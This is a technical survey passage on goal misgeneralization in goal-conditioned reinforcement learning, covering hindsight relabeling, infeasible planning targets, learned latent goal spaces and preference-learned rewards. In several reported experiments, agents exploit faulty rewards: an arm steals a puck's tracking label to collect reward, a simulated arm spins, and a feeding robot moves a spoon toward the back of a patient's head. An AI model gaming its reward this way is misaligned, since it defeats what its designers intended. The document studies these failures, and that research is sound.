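One trial is not enough, because a clumsy push can end at (12, 9) by accident. The experimenter should repeat the trial with the same start and several unfamiliar commands. If the object always ends near (12, 9), the policy is probably ignoring the command. If it stops at a different point on the edge for each command, the policy may be treating each unfamiliar goal as the nearest familiar one. If the final positions scatter, the policy has more likely lost competence.

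The hardest case is a policy that stops at the edge of the familiar region, because it may have stopped for lack of skill. To test this, the experimenter can place the object on the unfamiliar side and command a familiar goal, as in the benchmark of Yang and colleagues. If the robot reliably brings the object back, it can handle the object on that side. This shows much of the skill that the original task required, but not the ability to push in the opposite direction.

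The comparison also needs a baseline, because some familiar goal will often be close by chance. In the pipette task, training covered 10 of the 32 holes. When the commanded hole is one of the other 22, 10 of the 31 wrong holes are familiar, so random insertions into wrong holes would hit a familiar one 32% of the time. A much higher share would be evidence of goal misgeneralization. The experimenter would have to count trials without any insertion separately, since a robot that drops the pipette has not chosen a hole.

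If the suspected proxy is not a place, the experimenter can score behavior with a proxy reward that was not used in training. Abdel Sadek and colleagues did this in their grid worlds. In Keys and Chests, a proxy reward was hard to define, so they recorded the average number of keys the mouse carried. At most three chests were reachable in the distinguishing levels, so a mouse with more than three keys was probably collecting keys for their own sake.

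## Experiments that change how goals are relabeled

A policy trained on a narrow set of goals may head for a familiar goal when it gets an unfamiliar command. Hindsight relabeling widens the set with little extra effort, because a robot passes through far more states than a user specifies as goals. If the program labels experience with many of these states, the goal varies across the training data, and a policy that always goes to one place should no longer fit that data.

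This decorrelation argument works only if the robot's own experience includes cases where the goal and the proxy differ. Relabeling also turns each failure into a success at something else, so the data contain few examples of what an action does not achieve. Several experiments add such examples back in different ways.

### When new labels help

Suppose the commanded goal in the box-pushing maze is always the dead end with the red lamp, and a typical episode takes twelve pushes. If an episode ends at the lamp, the "final" strategy relabels it with the same goal, the lamp's square. The "future" strategy picks labels from random later steps in the episode, so about 74% of its labels are squares along the way.

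These labels vary a lot, but they don't help at the junction where the four dead ends meet. Every later square lies in the lamp's corridor, so turning into that corridor is the right move for all of them. A policy that ignores its goal therefore matches every recorded move at the junction. In Zhou and colleagues' terms, the goal adds 0 bits of information about the move.

Wrong turns make relabeling informative. If 10% of episodes end in the other three dead ends, equally often in each, achieved goals provide 0.63 bits about the move at the junction, while the original commands still provide none. If only 1% of episodes do so, the figure drops to 0.10 bits. Relabeling uses accidental variety but can't create it, so it works best alongside varied commands or deliberate exploration.

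The relabeling strategy matters when achieved goals share a feature. Suppose the robot always pushes the box until a wall stops it. With "final" labels, every goal is a square against a wall, and the rule "push until blocked" fits them all. "Future" labels also include squares in the middle of a corridor. If the reward is −1 for each step the box is off the goal, and the episode continues after the box arrives, a policy that pushes past one of these squares loses reward when that square is the goal.

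With goal pictures, "future" labels can strengthen the proxy. If the goal is a frame from before the robot reaches the box, the box is still at its starting position, so the robot only has to match its own position. A designer who wants frames that show the robot away from a box it has moved would have to let episodes continue until the robot walks away.

### Imitating one's own outcomes

Goal-conditioned supervised learning, which Ghosh and colleagues published in 2021, relies on relabeling completely. It uses no rewards and treats every trajectory as an expert demonstration of how to reach the states it passed through. The data are triples (s_t, a_t, g′), where g′ is a later state of the same trajectory, and training maximizes

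E[log π(a_t | s_t, g′)].

The original command does not appear in this objective. A policy that always pushes the box to the lamp would generate only trajectories that end at the lamp, and training on them would reinforce that behavior. Since g′ always comes after s_t, the data also contain few examples of what to do once the box is on its goal.

Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Learning from Success and Failure*, add a second evaluation of each trajectory, against the goal that the agent was trying to reach. Their network estimates the probability p(g | s, a) that action a in state s leads to goal g, and the policy chooses the action with the highest estimate. One loss raises this probability for relabeled goals. The other compares it with how close the final state s_T came to the original goal:

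L_o = E[γ^(T−t) H(p(g | s_t, a_t), sim(s_T, g))],

where H(x, y) = −y log x − (1 − y) log(1 − x) and sim is a learned similarity between 0 and 1.

For example, suppose the command specifies the left-hand dead end but the robot pushes the box to the lamp, and the similarity between the two outcomes is 0.05. If the network gives the turn toward the lamp a probability of 0.9 for this command, H is 2.19. H is lowest, at 0.20, when that probability is 0.05. Training therefore lowers the probability of the turn for this command, while the first loss keeps it high for commands that specify the lamp's dead end. The discount weakens the correction for early mistakes. With γ = 0.9, a wrong turn 20 steps before the end has 12% of the weight of the last step.

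A second network learns the similarity from the same trajectories by distinguishing pairs of states up to five steps apart from pairs that are further apart or come from different trajectories. Designers don't have to specify a distance, but the network can give high similarity to unrelated places that look alike. Zhang and colleagues saw this most clearly in a maze where the agent received only range-sensor readings. A policy trained with such a similarity could get credit for reaching a place that only looks like its goal.

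The first experiment tested the two losses separately and together in a space with a round obstacle. The agent got stuck when trained with only the relabeled-goal loss, improved slowly with only the original-goal loss, and did best with both. The original-goal loss made up a growing share of the total as training continued, because the agent had less left to learn from relabeled successes.

Two further experiments are more directly relevant to the decorrelation argument. In one, the researchers trained a policy for ten steps to move right whatever the goal, then trained it normally on goals from the whole space. The policy never recovered under ordinary goal-conditioned supervised learning, because relabeling turned each rightward trajectory into a successful example of reaching a goal on the right. A version that gives better trajectories more weight also failed, as did a standard Q-learning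 method with hindsight relabeling. With the negative-feedback method, the policy performed almost as well as one that started without this bias.

In the other experiment, all goals were in one room of a four-room maze for 20,000 episodes, and then in the diagonally opposite room. The agents kept their policies and stored experience and were not told about the change. Every method got worse when the goals moved, but negative feedback brought the average distance to the goal back to its earlier level. Ordinary goal-conditioned supervised learning did worst throughout. Zhang and colleagues attribute such failures to trajectories that still end in the old room and count as successes for goals there.

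Relabeling could plausibly preserve an old goal in this way after the commands have changed. However, the results give only the agents' distance to the new goal, not where they went. The agents also kept learning after the switch, so the experiment measures how quickly the old behavior disappears rather than how a fixed policy generalizes.

Contrastive reinforcement learning also recovered from the rightward habit, and it uses random states from other trajectories as negative examples rather than original goals. Any comparison with outcomes that the action did not produce may therefore be enough to break the cycle.

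The choice of negative examples affects which features of the goal the policy learns. In a driving task, the goal was to reach a position and stop there. The contrastive method reached the position but tended to neglect the velocity. Zhang and colleagues explain that position is the easiest way to tell a state from the negative examples, which are random states from other trajectories, because velocities vary in much the same way across trajectories.

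Relabeling can also erase requirements about the route. Zhang and colleagues tested this with an agent that traveled between the bottom left and top right corners of a square. It had to pass through the top left corner on the way up and the bottom right corner on the way back. A direct trip breaks this rule, but once relabeled, it counts as a successful example of reaching its endpoint. The researchers discarded relabeled segments that skipped the required corner and set the target probability for complete rule-breaking trajectories to zero. Their policy followed the rule more reliably than two reward-based methods that received a penalty at the end of the trip. Those methods also needed the penalty in their relabeled copies, because relabeling would otherwise have rewarded the shortcut. In all cases, the designers had to supply the rule, and negative feedback only helped the policy learn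 it.

### Targets that cannot be reached

Planning agents that choose their own intermediate targets need a different kind of negative example. In these agents, a generator network proposes targets, an evaluator estimates how hard they are to reach, and a goal-conditioned policy moves toward the chosen one. *Identifying and Addressing Delusions for Target-Directed Decision Making* (Zhao, Sylvain and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when the evaluator has learned only from hindsight labels. The revised version is titled *Rejecting Hallucinated State Targets during Planning*.

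The test environment, SwordShieldMonster, is a grid game in which an agent must collect a sword and a shield and then reach a monster. The agent gets a reward only at the end, and the episode ends early if it steps on lava or meets the monster without both items. The states fall into four groups according to which items the agent holds. Because the agent cannot drop an item, it can never return to a group in which it held fewer.

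| Target | Example in the game | Labels that teach the evaluator about it |
|---|---|---|
| Feasible | A free square the agent can get to | Goals from the same episode, and from other episodes for distant targets |
| Never feasible | A square enclosed by lava, or a picture with no agent in it | Targets proposed by the generator |
| Infeasible for now | A state without the sword, when the agent already holds it | Goals from other episodes, and some from earlier in the same episode |

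The evaluator cannot learn from "future" labels that a target is infeasible, because the agent reached every such label from the state it is paired with. An evaluator that rates every target as reachable therefore fits the data perfectly. If the generator proposes an impossible state near the monster, the evaluator may rate it as close to everything, in which case the planner treats it as a shortcut.

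The "episode" strategy also uses labels from earlier in the same trajectory, so it includes some states that the agent can no longer reach, but only those that occurred in that episode. If the agent took the sword first, the episode contains no state in which it held only the shield. The evaluator would need a label from another episode to learn that an agent holding only the sword cannot reach that state. Short episodes make this problem worse because they cover little of the map.

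Zhao and colleagues therefore added two strategies. "Pertask" takes goals from any stored episode of the same task, much like the "random" strategy of Andrychowicz and colleagues. "Generate" uses targets produced by the generator at training time, so the evaluator is trained on the kind of proposals it will have to evaluate. Generate can supply impossible states, which Pertask cannot because no agent has ever visited one, but it adds computation.

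The default mixture starts with two thirds episode labels and one third pertask labels. The program then replaces a quarter of all labels with generated ones, which leaves 50% episode, 25% pertask and 25% generated.

### Learning a distribution of distances

Labels for infeasible targets help only if the learning rule can draw the right conclusion from them. The evaluator in the revised paper learns D(s, g), the number of steps that the current policy needs to get from state s to target g. After a step from s to s′, it moves its estimate toward

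D(s, g) ← 1 + D(s′, g),

where D(s′, g) is 0 if s′ satisfies the target and infinite if the episode ended there without reaching it.

The evaluator doesn't need labels for infeasible targets, because its distance estimates for them keep growing during training. Suppose it starts by assigning a distance of 3 to an infeasible target from every state. No state ever satisfies the target, so one round of updates raises every estimate to at least 4, the next to at least 5, and so on without limit. For a feasible target, the estimate stays at 0 where the target is satisfied, so the other estimates settle at finite values.

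The network outputs a histogram over 16 distances instead of a single number. Adding up the first few bars gives the probability of reaching the target within that many steps, so planners with different time limits can use the same network. For example, if the bars for three and four steps hold 50% and 30% and the last bar holds the rest, the chance of arriving within four steps is 80%. The last bar covers both distant and unreachable targets, so a reachable target 20 steps away looks the same as one enclosed by lava. The planner therefore has to divide long routes into shorter stages.

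The rule cannot correct every estimate that involves an impossible state. The evaluator can learn that no real state leads to an impossible one, but it cannot learn the distance from an impossible state to the monster, because no recorded step starts in an impossible state. Learning that the state is unreachable is usually enough for planning, since any route through it must first reach it.

### Results in new layouts

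For each run, Zhao and colleagues created 50 training tasks on 12 × 12 grids with a lava density of 0.4. Agents trained for 1.5 million steps, starting from any square and with any combination of items. The tests used 20 new layouts at each of four densities from 0.25 to 0.55, and the agent always started them empty-handed on the far side from the monster. The researchers repeated everything with 20 random seeds and calculated the true distances, so they knew which targets were infeasible.

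The experiments tested two planners, Skipper and LEAP. Skipper connects proposed targets into a graph and finds the best route through it, so it has alternatives if one target is bad. LEAP searches for a single chain of targets that leads to the final goal. In Skipper's tests, about 3% of the generator's proposals were never feasible and about 5% were infeasible for now. If each target in a chain of three had an 8% chance of being infeasible, about 22% of chains would contain at least one infeasible target. The true share could be higher, because the search favors chains that look short, and an infeasible target can make a chain look shorter than any real route. LEAP failed so often on the large grids that the researchers tested it on 8 × 8 grids instead.

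The original paper changed the labels used to train each planner's own distance estimates. Skipper did worst when all labels were "pertask" labels. Its estimates were good for distant and infeasible targets but poor for nearby ones, which the planner relies on at every step. Generated labels alone also performed poorly in new layouts, although they greatly reduced how often the planner chose infeasible targets. With "episode" labels alone, estimates for feasible targets were accurate, but the planner still accepted many infeasible ones. Mixtures with at least half "episode" labels did significantly better than any single type of label.

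The revised paper kept Skipper's own estimates and added the separate evaluator. Skipper then chose fewer infeasible targets of both types and succeeded more often in new layouts. The best mixture for Skipper in SwordShieldMonster was half "episode" and half "pertask", which suggests that temporarily infeasible targets caused most of the loss in performance. In a simpler game without the sword and shield, no target is temporarily infeasible. Skipper did well there even with ordinary labels, and the mixture with the most generated labels did best. LEAP gained more from the evaluator in this simpler game than in SwordShieldMonster.

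Labels that help the evaluator can harm the generator. When Zhao and colleagues trained the generator on "episode" or "pertask" labels, it proposed temporarily infeasible targets much more often than with "future" labels, because it learned to generate states that the agent had already passed and could not return to. They therefore used "future" labels for the generator and mixed labels for the evaluator.

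The evaluator was also tested with an agent called Dyna, which uses imagined steps as additional training data. Dyna performed better on its training tasks when it skipped imagined steps that the evaluator gave less than a 5% chance of being possible. In another test, each target included a chosen square and every square within one step of it, up to five states in all. Such a target is infeasible only if all of its states are. The evaluator's estimates improved for these targets too.

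All of these results come from small grid worlds whose rules stayed the same. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Zhao's thesis, acknowledges that the approach would not generalize to environments that respond differently to actions. If a new version of the game let the agent drop its sword, the evaluator would reject targets that had become reachable.

### Wrong goal or wrong estimate?

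The thesis describes goal misgeneralization as a form of delusional planning in which an agent competently pursues a problematic target. In its account, a generator that proposes fewer infeasible targets directly reduces goal misgeneralization. A better evaluator reduces both goal misgeneralization and capability failures, because judging a target requires knowing whether and how the agent can reach it.

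One can object that the error is in the planner's beliefs, not its goal. When Skipper heads for a state it can no longer reach, its distance estimates have wrongly placed that state on the way to the monster. The planner still ranks routes by how well they lead to the monster, and the goal-conditioned policy below it correctly pursues the infeasible target it receives.

Correcting only the estimates would help settle the question. An agent with a false belief should then take a real route to the monster, while an agent that had learned to seek some other object would find a better route to that object. The revised experiment comes close to this test. It kept Skipper's task, generator and policy design but improved the feasibility estimates, and Skipper reached the monster more often. This supports the objection, although the evaluator was present throughout training and could also have influenced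 what the policy learned.

Definitions based on behavior distinguish less sharply between false beliefs and goal misgeneralization. Under Shah and colleagues' definition, a false belief could produce goal misgeneralization if it led a capable agent to a reachable but useless place in every new layout. Pursuing an infeasible target would not count on its own.

A feasibility evaluator makes planning more reliable whatever the goal is. If training had already given the agent a proxy goal, better distance estimates would help it reach that proxy more efficiently. Ngo and colleagues made a similar argument about better world models. The thesis's claim that the evaluator reduces goal misgeneralization therefore applies to mistakes about intermediate targets, and there is little reason to extend it to mistakes about the final goal.

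### Updating every goal at once

If the set of goals is finite, a program can avoid choosing labels by using every goal for every step. A walk to the supermarket that passes the dentist then counts as a success for "go to the dentist" and a failure for "go to the office". Matthews and colleagues developed an efficient way to do this, called Learning Everything all at Once (LEO). An ordinary goal-conditioned network takes a state and a goal and outputs a value for each action. LEO takes only the state and outputs a table with a row for each goal and a column for each action. A single update adjusts the recorded action's value in every row, moving Q_g(s, a) toward

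r(s′, g) + γ max_{a′} Q_g(s′, a′).

To act, the program looks up the row for the commanded goal and takes the action with the highest value.

With 512 goals, LEO ran only 34% slower than learning about one goal at a time, and 264 times faster than copying each step for every goal. Because the labels do not depend on what happened, LEO also avoids the bias toward lucky outcomes in random environments. A failed attempt at a goal counts as a failure in that goal's row.

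LEO also works when a state achieves several goals at once, whereas hindsight relabeling assumes that each state achieves only one. In Craftax, the game Matthews and colleagues used, a single frame can satisfy "have a stone pickaxe", "have five pieces of wood" and "have a furnace on the right". Relabeling with one of these at random would mostly select goals that the agent achieves all the time, and rarely the difficult ones. Complete states would not work as goals either, because the game generates a new world for every episode and the agent never sees the same view twice.

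On the full game, hindsight relabeling improved a Q-learning agent only slightly. LEO did much better, especially on difficult goals, but it was often worse than the other methods on easy ones. On a simpler version with 136 goals, LEO did worse than Q-learning with hindsight relabeling. Matthews and colleagues suggest that the network must divide its capacity among all the goals, since its input does not indicate which row the program will use.

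Their solution, Dual LEO, trains an ordinary goal-conditioned network alongside LEO. For the goal of having one piece of coal, LEO learned early to succeed some of the time. Its successes gave the ordinary network examples to learn from, and that network eventually did much better than LEO, though it had never learned the goal when trained alone. The best version of Dual LEO clearly outperformed every other method on the full game.

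The experiments measured only success at commanded goals, but LEO's design limits how an agent could pursue the wrong one. The agent cannot ignore the commanded goal, because the program selects that goal's row, but training can still produce the same behavior in two rows. If the box were in a dead end exactly when it was beside a lamp throughout training, "box in a dead end" and "box beside a lamp" would have identical rewards at every step, and more updates would not separate them. Craftax's newly generated worlds should make such coincidences rarer, because they place objects in new surroundings.

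The design also rules out unfamiliar commands, because a goal outside the list has no row. In mazes where a simulated four-legged robot could be given any position as its goal, Matthews and colleagues placed a grid over the floor and used the grid point nearest to the goal. LEO did better than the other methods in the smaller maze and about as well as the best of them in the larger one. Such a grid becomes impractical when goals have many dimensions, as pictures do. A policy for such goals has to generalize from practiced goals to new ones, and how it does so depends on how goals are represented in the goal space.

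## Experiments on learned goal spaces

When a goal is given as an image, the training program must measure how closely the current camera image matches it. Comparing pixels works badly because two nearly identical arrangements of objects can differ in many pixels. Designers therefore often train a network to compress each image into a short list of numbers, called a latent code, and compare the codes instead. This comparison ignores anything the code leaves out, so the policy can end up being trained on a proxy goal that the designers didn't choose.

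### Rewards from an autoencoder

Nair, Pong and colleagues (2018), in *Visual Reinforcement Learning with Imagined Goals*, trained robot arms with this kind of goal space. The robot first moves at random while a camera records it. The images train a variational autoencoder, in which an encoder turns an image s into a probability distribution q(z | s) over codes z, and a decoder tries to redraw the image from a code. Training maximizes

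E[log p(s | z)] − β D_KL(q(z | s) ‖ p(z)).

The first term is higher when the decoder redraws the image more accurately. The second penalizes codes that stray from a standard bell curve p(z), which limits how much information a code can carry, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The average code for an image, e(s), then replaces the image as the policy's input, and the reward is

r(s, g) = −‖e(s) − e(g)‖.

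The autoencoder also supplies goals for practice. The program fits a bell curve to the codes of the recorded images, then draws a random code from it as the robot's goal. For hindsight relabeling, half of the new goals were random codes and half came from the "future" strategy. This mixture worked much better than either source alone.

When a real robot arm was trained with latent distances to push a puck, the puck ended an average of 4.5 centimeters from its target, compared with 14.9 centimeters when training used hindsight relabeling and pixel distances. A latent distance can therefore work well enough to train a robot to move an object.

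The training objective does not guarantee this, however. The autoencoder learns to reconstruct pixels whether or not they matter to the user, and an arm that covers 600 pixels affects the reconstructed image far more than a puck that covers 20. The penalty discourages storing information, so the encoder may record the puck's position only weakly or not at all.

For example, suppose the code has one part for the arm's position a and one for the puck's position b, both in centimeters along the table:

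z = (0.1a, 0.01b).

The goal picture shows the arm at 20 and the puck at 30, so its code is (2.0, 0.3). The arm starts at 0 and the puck at 10.

| Outcome | Code | Latent distance | Puck to target (cm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing moved | (0, 0.1) | 2.01 | 20 |
| Arm as pictured, puck not moved | (2.0, 0.1) | 0.20 | 20 |
| Puck on target, arm 5 cm off | (2.5, 0.3) | 0.50 | 0 |
| Both as pictured | (2.0, 0.3) | 0 | 0 |

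Moving only the arm removes 90% of the latent distance and earns a higher reward than putting the puck exactly on its target but leaving the arm 5 centimeters out of place.

The best final position still has both the arm and the puck in place, but reaching it may lower the total reward. Suppose that fetching the puck keeps the arm's code an average of 1.0 further from the goal for ten steps. This loses 10 units of reward, and a correctly placed puck adds back only 0.2 per step. Even without discounting, the push increases the total reward only if the episode lasts more than 50 further steps. If the code left out the puck completely, the push would never increase the total reward.

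Backgrounds can have the same effect. If the camera is on a mobile robot, turning to face the wall shown in the goal picture may bring the codes close together, regardless of where the box is.

In all these cases the reward measures the wrong thing, so none of them is goal misgeneralization by Langosco and colleagues' criterion. The problem would not show up in a log of latent distances, because the arm-only policy scores well on that measure. Nair and colleagues' learning curve for the real pushing task shows only the latent reward, so their measurements of the puck, made by hand in 15 trials, are much better evidence that the robot learned the intended task.

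Practicing with random codes may help separate the arm from the puck. The fitted bell curve treats the numbers in the code as independent, so a random goal can combine an arm position and a puck position that rarely occurred together. But *Physically-Grounded Goal Imagination* (2025) notes that such goals can be physically implausible or unreachable. Random codes also cannot separate the arm from the puck if both affect the same number in the code.

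Nair and colleagues tested one distribution shift. A policy trained with two pucks on the table did equally well when the table held zero, one or two. They also noticed that as a policy improves, it reaches situations missing from the random recordings, and the codes for these situations may be arbitrary. So they kept training the autoencoder on new images, which improved performance. More images make the codes more reliable, but they contain no information about which object the user cares about.

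### Distractors

A goal space can also include things that the robot cannot control. Laversanne-Finot, Péré and Oudeyer (2018), in *Curiosity Driven Exploration of Learned Disentangled Goal Spaces*, simulated an arm that could grasp and move one ball while a second ball moved at random. An ordinary autoencoder produced an entangled goal space, in which single numbers mixed information about both balls, while a version with a stronger penalty β produced a disentangled one, in which different numbers described different balls.

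The agent stored every motor program it tried, together with the code of the resulting image. For a new goal, it looked up the program whose result was closest to that goal and repeated it with some variation. This resembles hindsight relabeling, since every result is treated as a goal that the program which produced it can achieve.

The wandering ball can make this lookup select the wrong program. Suppose program A left the movable ball 0.1 from its goal position, while the wandering ball happened to be 0.8 from its own. With program B, these distances were 0.6 and 0.1. The combined Euclidean distances are 0.81 for A and 0.61 for B, so the agent repeats B, although A was better at placing the only ball the agent can control. B gets credit for something the agent did not cause, as with the lucky jump in a random environment.

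To avoid this, the researchers divided the code into pairs of numbers and let the agent choose goals within one pair at a time. The agent favored pairs where its accuracy was improving. The researchers measured how many of 900 grid cells the movable ball reached over 10,000 episodes, averaging 20 runs for each method. With the disentangled space, the agent soon concentrated on the numbers for the movable ball and explored as well as an agent that received the true positions. With the entangled space, dividing the code made exploration worse because each pair described the movable ball only partly, and chance correlations led the agent to repeat programs that had no effect on the ball.

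The experiment measured the variety of outcomes, not whether the agent pursued the wrong goal after a change. But it shows that the structure of a goal space can determine whether an agent credits its actions with affecting the right object.

Distractors are even more harmful when an agent prefers unfamiliar goals. *GRIMGEP* (Kovač, Laversanne-Finot and Oudeyer, 2020) used a simulated apartment with three rooms and a television. When the agent switched the television on, the screen showed a random photograph from a set of 50,000, with a new one about every ten steps. The agent chose its practice goals from images it had seen, favoring rare ones, so it kept choosing photographs it could not make the television show again.

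The proposed remedy, GRIMGEP, groups similar images and estimates how much the agent's performance has recently changed in each group. It then favors goals from groups with large changes, since the agent is either learning those goals or forgetting them. Performance on television goals hardly changes, so the agent rarely chooses them.

The researchers added this filter to two methods that favor rare images, CountBased and Skew-Fit. The test used 20 goal pictures of objects other than the television. The score measures how well the objects visible at the end of an episode match those in the goal picture, with 1 for a perfect match.

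| Method | Television goals without filter | With filter | Score without filter | With filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CountBased | 80% | 10% | 0.15 | 0.48 |
| Skew-Fit, weak preference for rare images | 45% | 10% | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| Skew-Fit, strong preference | 23% | 15% | 0.37 | 0.54 |

Without the filter, the agents also lost skills they had already learned. This looks more like lost competence than a wrong goal, because the agents spent much of their training on targets they could not reach. The filter left the latent-distance reward unchanged, so it could not have corrected an encoder that left out the important object.

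### A separate code for each object

One remedy, when a single code for the whole scene mixes the arm with the object, is to give each object its own code. *Self-Supervised Visual Reinforcement Learning with Object-Centric Representations* (Zadaianchuk, Seitzer and Martius, 2020) uses a network that finds the objects in an image and describes each by its appearance and position. A goal specifies one object and a new position for it. The program finds the object whose appearance best matches the goal, and the reward is the negative distance between that object's position and the goal position. If no object looks similar enough, the agent gets a fixed penalty.

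With this reward function, the agent earns no reward for moving the arm to its place in the picture when the goal specifies a puck. In a task with two pucks in random starting positions, the method brought them significantly closer to their targets than Nair and colleagues' method or Skew-Fit did. In an easier task with fixed starting positions, it only matched the better of those two methods. It also performed much worse than an agent that received the true positions. The researchers suspect this was partly because the network handled hidden objects badly.

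An earlier version of the reward caused the confusion between arm and object that the method is meant to prevent. It tracked each object from frame to frame by an identification number instead of matching appearances. The tracking network relied on the assumption that two objects could not be in the same place, but the arm can block the camera's view of a puck. The agent learned to hold the arm above the puck until the puck's number passed to the arm. It then moved the arm to the puck's goal position and received the reward while the puck stayed behind.

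This is again a fault in the reward. Separate codes are not enough if the agent can influence which code belongs to which object. Matching by appearance prevented this exploit, but a robot whose gripper looked like the puck might find a similar one.

### A robot that learned to spin

A program can also learn the whole reward function from human judgments. It shows people pairs of recorded movements, A and B, asks which is better, and fits a reward r so that the probability of preferring B is

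e^(r(B)) / (e^(r(A)) + e^(r(B))),

where r(A) and r(B) are the total rewards of the two movements. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, studied how this can go wrong. They generated the judgments from a known true reward, so they could compare it with the learned one.

In one task, a simulated arm had to move its tip to a target. After training on 52,326 comparisons, the learned reward ranked the better movement higher in 96.6% of new pairs. But a policy trained on this reward made the arm fold up and spin very fast.

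| | Policy trained on the learned reward | Policy trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Score on the learned reward | 45.0 | 3.4 |
| Score on the true reward | −42.7 | −5.6 |
| Success rate | 10% | 83% |

High speed and high reward were weakly correlated in the recorded movements, so the learned reward included a small bonus for speed. The bonus had little effect at the recorded speeds, but it outweighed everything else in the reward at the much higher speeds of a spinning arm. Removing joint angles, speeds and other irrelevant inputs from the reward model greatly improved the policy.

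A different kind of shortcut appeared in a feeding task, where nearly all the recorded movements approached the patient's mouth from the front. The learned reward therefore depended on the signed difference between the positions of the spoon and mouth rather than the distance between them. Because the signed difference keeps falling as the spoon passes the mouth, the reward encouraged the robot to move the spoon toward the back of the patient's head. A policy trained on this reward succeeded in 60% of attempts, compared with 99% for one trained on the true reward. Removing irrelevant inputs did not help, because the spoon's position relative to the mouth is relevant to feeding.

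The arm spun because the reward model generalized badly, not because the policy misgeneralized its goal. The reward model was accurate on recorded movements but wrong about the new ones that the policy produced. The spinning policy earned about 13 times as much learned reward as the policy that reached for the target, so it was very good at the task it was trained on. It was already spinning during training, before any change of environment. Tien and colleagues also distinguish this kind of reward model failure from goal misgeneralization.

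A latent-distance reward has a similar weakness, because the policy can find images that the encoder was not trained on but whose codes are close to the goal's. To keep the policy near familiar situations, Tien and colleagues added a penalty for leaving the training distribution, but performance became even worse because the policy exploited the penalty as well.

### Describing a goal by how far away it is

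An autoencoder weights features by their effect on the picture. *Dual Goal Representations* instead proposes to describe a goal by the temporal distance to it from every state. If the reward is 1 on arrival and V\*(s, g) is the best possible expected return, this distance is

d\*(s, g) = log_γ V\*(s, g).

With γ = 0.9, a goal that the agent can reliably reach in three steps has a value of 0.729 and a distance of 3. The dual representation of g is the function that gives d\*(s, g) for each s. For example, in a corridor with four squares A, B, C and D, goal D is represented by the list (3, 2, 1, 0) and goal A by (0, 1, 2, 3).

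The paper's sufficiency theorem establishes that, for every environment, there is a policy that sees only the current state and the list for g, yet achieves the best possible return for every goal. In the corridor, for example, a robot on square B with the list (3, 2, 1, 0) can see that C is one step from the goal and A is three steps away, so it should move to C. The policy must also know which action leads to C, but this does not depend on the goal.

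A second theorem shows that two pictures of the same underlying state have identical dual representations, as long as each picture belongs to only one state and the reward depends only on that state. The goal description would therefore leave out irrelevant detail, such as a photograph on a television. It would still include the robot's own position, because the robot can control it.

Distances do give the object a more sensible weight, however, because they don't depend on how many pixels it covers. If the robot is where the goal image shows it but the box hasn't moved, the goal is still many steps away, since the robot has to fetch the box, push it and walk back.

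The sufficiency theorem proves that a good policy exists, but not that training will find it or that a policy trained in one maze will work in another. True distances are also usually unknown, so a network learns ψ(s) and φ(g) from recorded data such that ψ(s)ᵀφ(g) approximates a transformed distance. The policy receives φ(g) as its goal.

Across 13 simulated tasks without camera images, policies with this input succeeded in 41% of attempts on average, compared with 34% for policies that received the original goals. They did much better at arranging two cubes (60% against 35%) but worse at dribbling a ball to a target (31% against 47%). On two puzzles with camera images, policies with this input never succeeded, while policies that received the original goal images succeeded in 22% and 65% of attempts. According to the paper, the likely reason is that φ processes the goal image separately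 from the current image, which makes the two harder to compare.

The dual representation was more robust than the original goals when the researchers added random noise to the goals in three test environments. This supports the theorem about irrelevant detail, but the researchers did not test a shortcut such as the red lamp.

### Exact, corrupted and random distances

*Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?* tested whether more accurate distances improve the policies by replacing the learned goal description with an exact one and leaving the rest of the training unchanged. The experiments used simulated mazes, where a program can calculate the exact number of steps between squares. The goal description listed the distances from up to 256 landmark squares.

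Six of the nine comparisons showed no statistically distinguishable difference. The exact distances did better in two, by 6.4 and 19.5 percentage points, and worse in one, by 8.2 points.

The researchers then corrupted the exact distances used to describe goals for a four-legged robot in a large maze. The strongest corruption of long distances left nearby goals in almost perfect order but tended to rank distant ones in reverse. Success fell by 6.4 points with one learning algorithm and 5.1 with another, and neither change was statistically distinguishable from zero. Describing each square with a list of random numbers, which contained no information about distance, gave a success rate of 31.9%, compared with 30.0% for exact distances and 32.2% for learned ones. The policy seems to have used the goal description mainly to identify the goal's square.

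The robot's own position mattered much more. Adding random numbers that identified its current square more than doubled the success rate. A more practical method needs only the robot's coordinates x and y. It adds 256 numbers of the form sin(2πb·(x, y)) and cos(2πb·(x, y)), with a different random vector b for each pair. These numbers make nearby positions easier for the network to tell apart. They raised success from 32% to 84% with the learned goal description, and from 16% to 71% without any special goal description.

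Most failures in this maze therefore seem to have come from a poor sense of the robot's current position, not from a poor description of its goal. These failures show a lack of competence, but a researcher who saw only the low success rate could easily have blamed the goal space. The benefit did not extend to object-handling tasks or to mazes where a simple point replaces the robot. The researchers did not test camera images.

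The study also did not test distribution shift. It held out five goals for testing, but the robot was trained and tested in the same unchanged maze. Hindsight relabeling could use squares throughout the maze as goals, so the policy could learn which square each random list represented. A random list for a square that had never been a goal would be useless, whereas exact distances would still show which squares are near it. The results are strong evidence that accurate distances add little under familiar conditions, but they do not show whether distances prevent a policy from learning a proxy.

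### Failures of representation and failures of dynamics

When the goal changes, an agent's encoder may represent the scene incorrectly, or the agent may incorrectly predict the effects of its actions. These two errors are hard to tell apart. *AnyGoal* (Nam, Mahajan et al., 2026) separated them by testing world models, which are networks that predict what will happen after an action. A planner uses such a model to compare sequences of actions and carries out the one predicted to end closest to the goal.

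The researchers trained the models on recordings of experts performing four tasks, such as Push-T, in which the expert pushes a T-shaped block into a target position. They then tested the models on eight new tasks with the same physics. In one of these, Avoid-T, the agent has to move around the same block without touching it. Each position and action in the new tasks appeared in the recordings, but many of the combinations were rare.

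Five models received camera images, and three received the true positions of all objects. The encoder cannot be the cause when a model with the true positions fails. If such a model succeeds where a model with images fails, the representation is the likely cause of the failure.

Both kinds of failure occurred. Planning with the true positions worked at least as well as on the original task when the new task required only free movement. When the new task required contact with objects, planning consistently got worse, and prediction errors often grew 10 to 1,000 times larger. A better goal space could not have fixed these failures, because they came from the dynamics.

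The clearest failure of representation came from a task in which an agent moves between two rooms. Only the agent's position changes, so the new task contained no unfamiliar images. The models predicted the new movements more accurately than the original ones, but planning got worse for the models that used images and stayed stable for those given the true positions. The learned codes apparently distorted the distances that the planner used to compare outcomes, so accurate prediction does not guarantee that the distance between two codes measures progress well.

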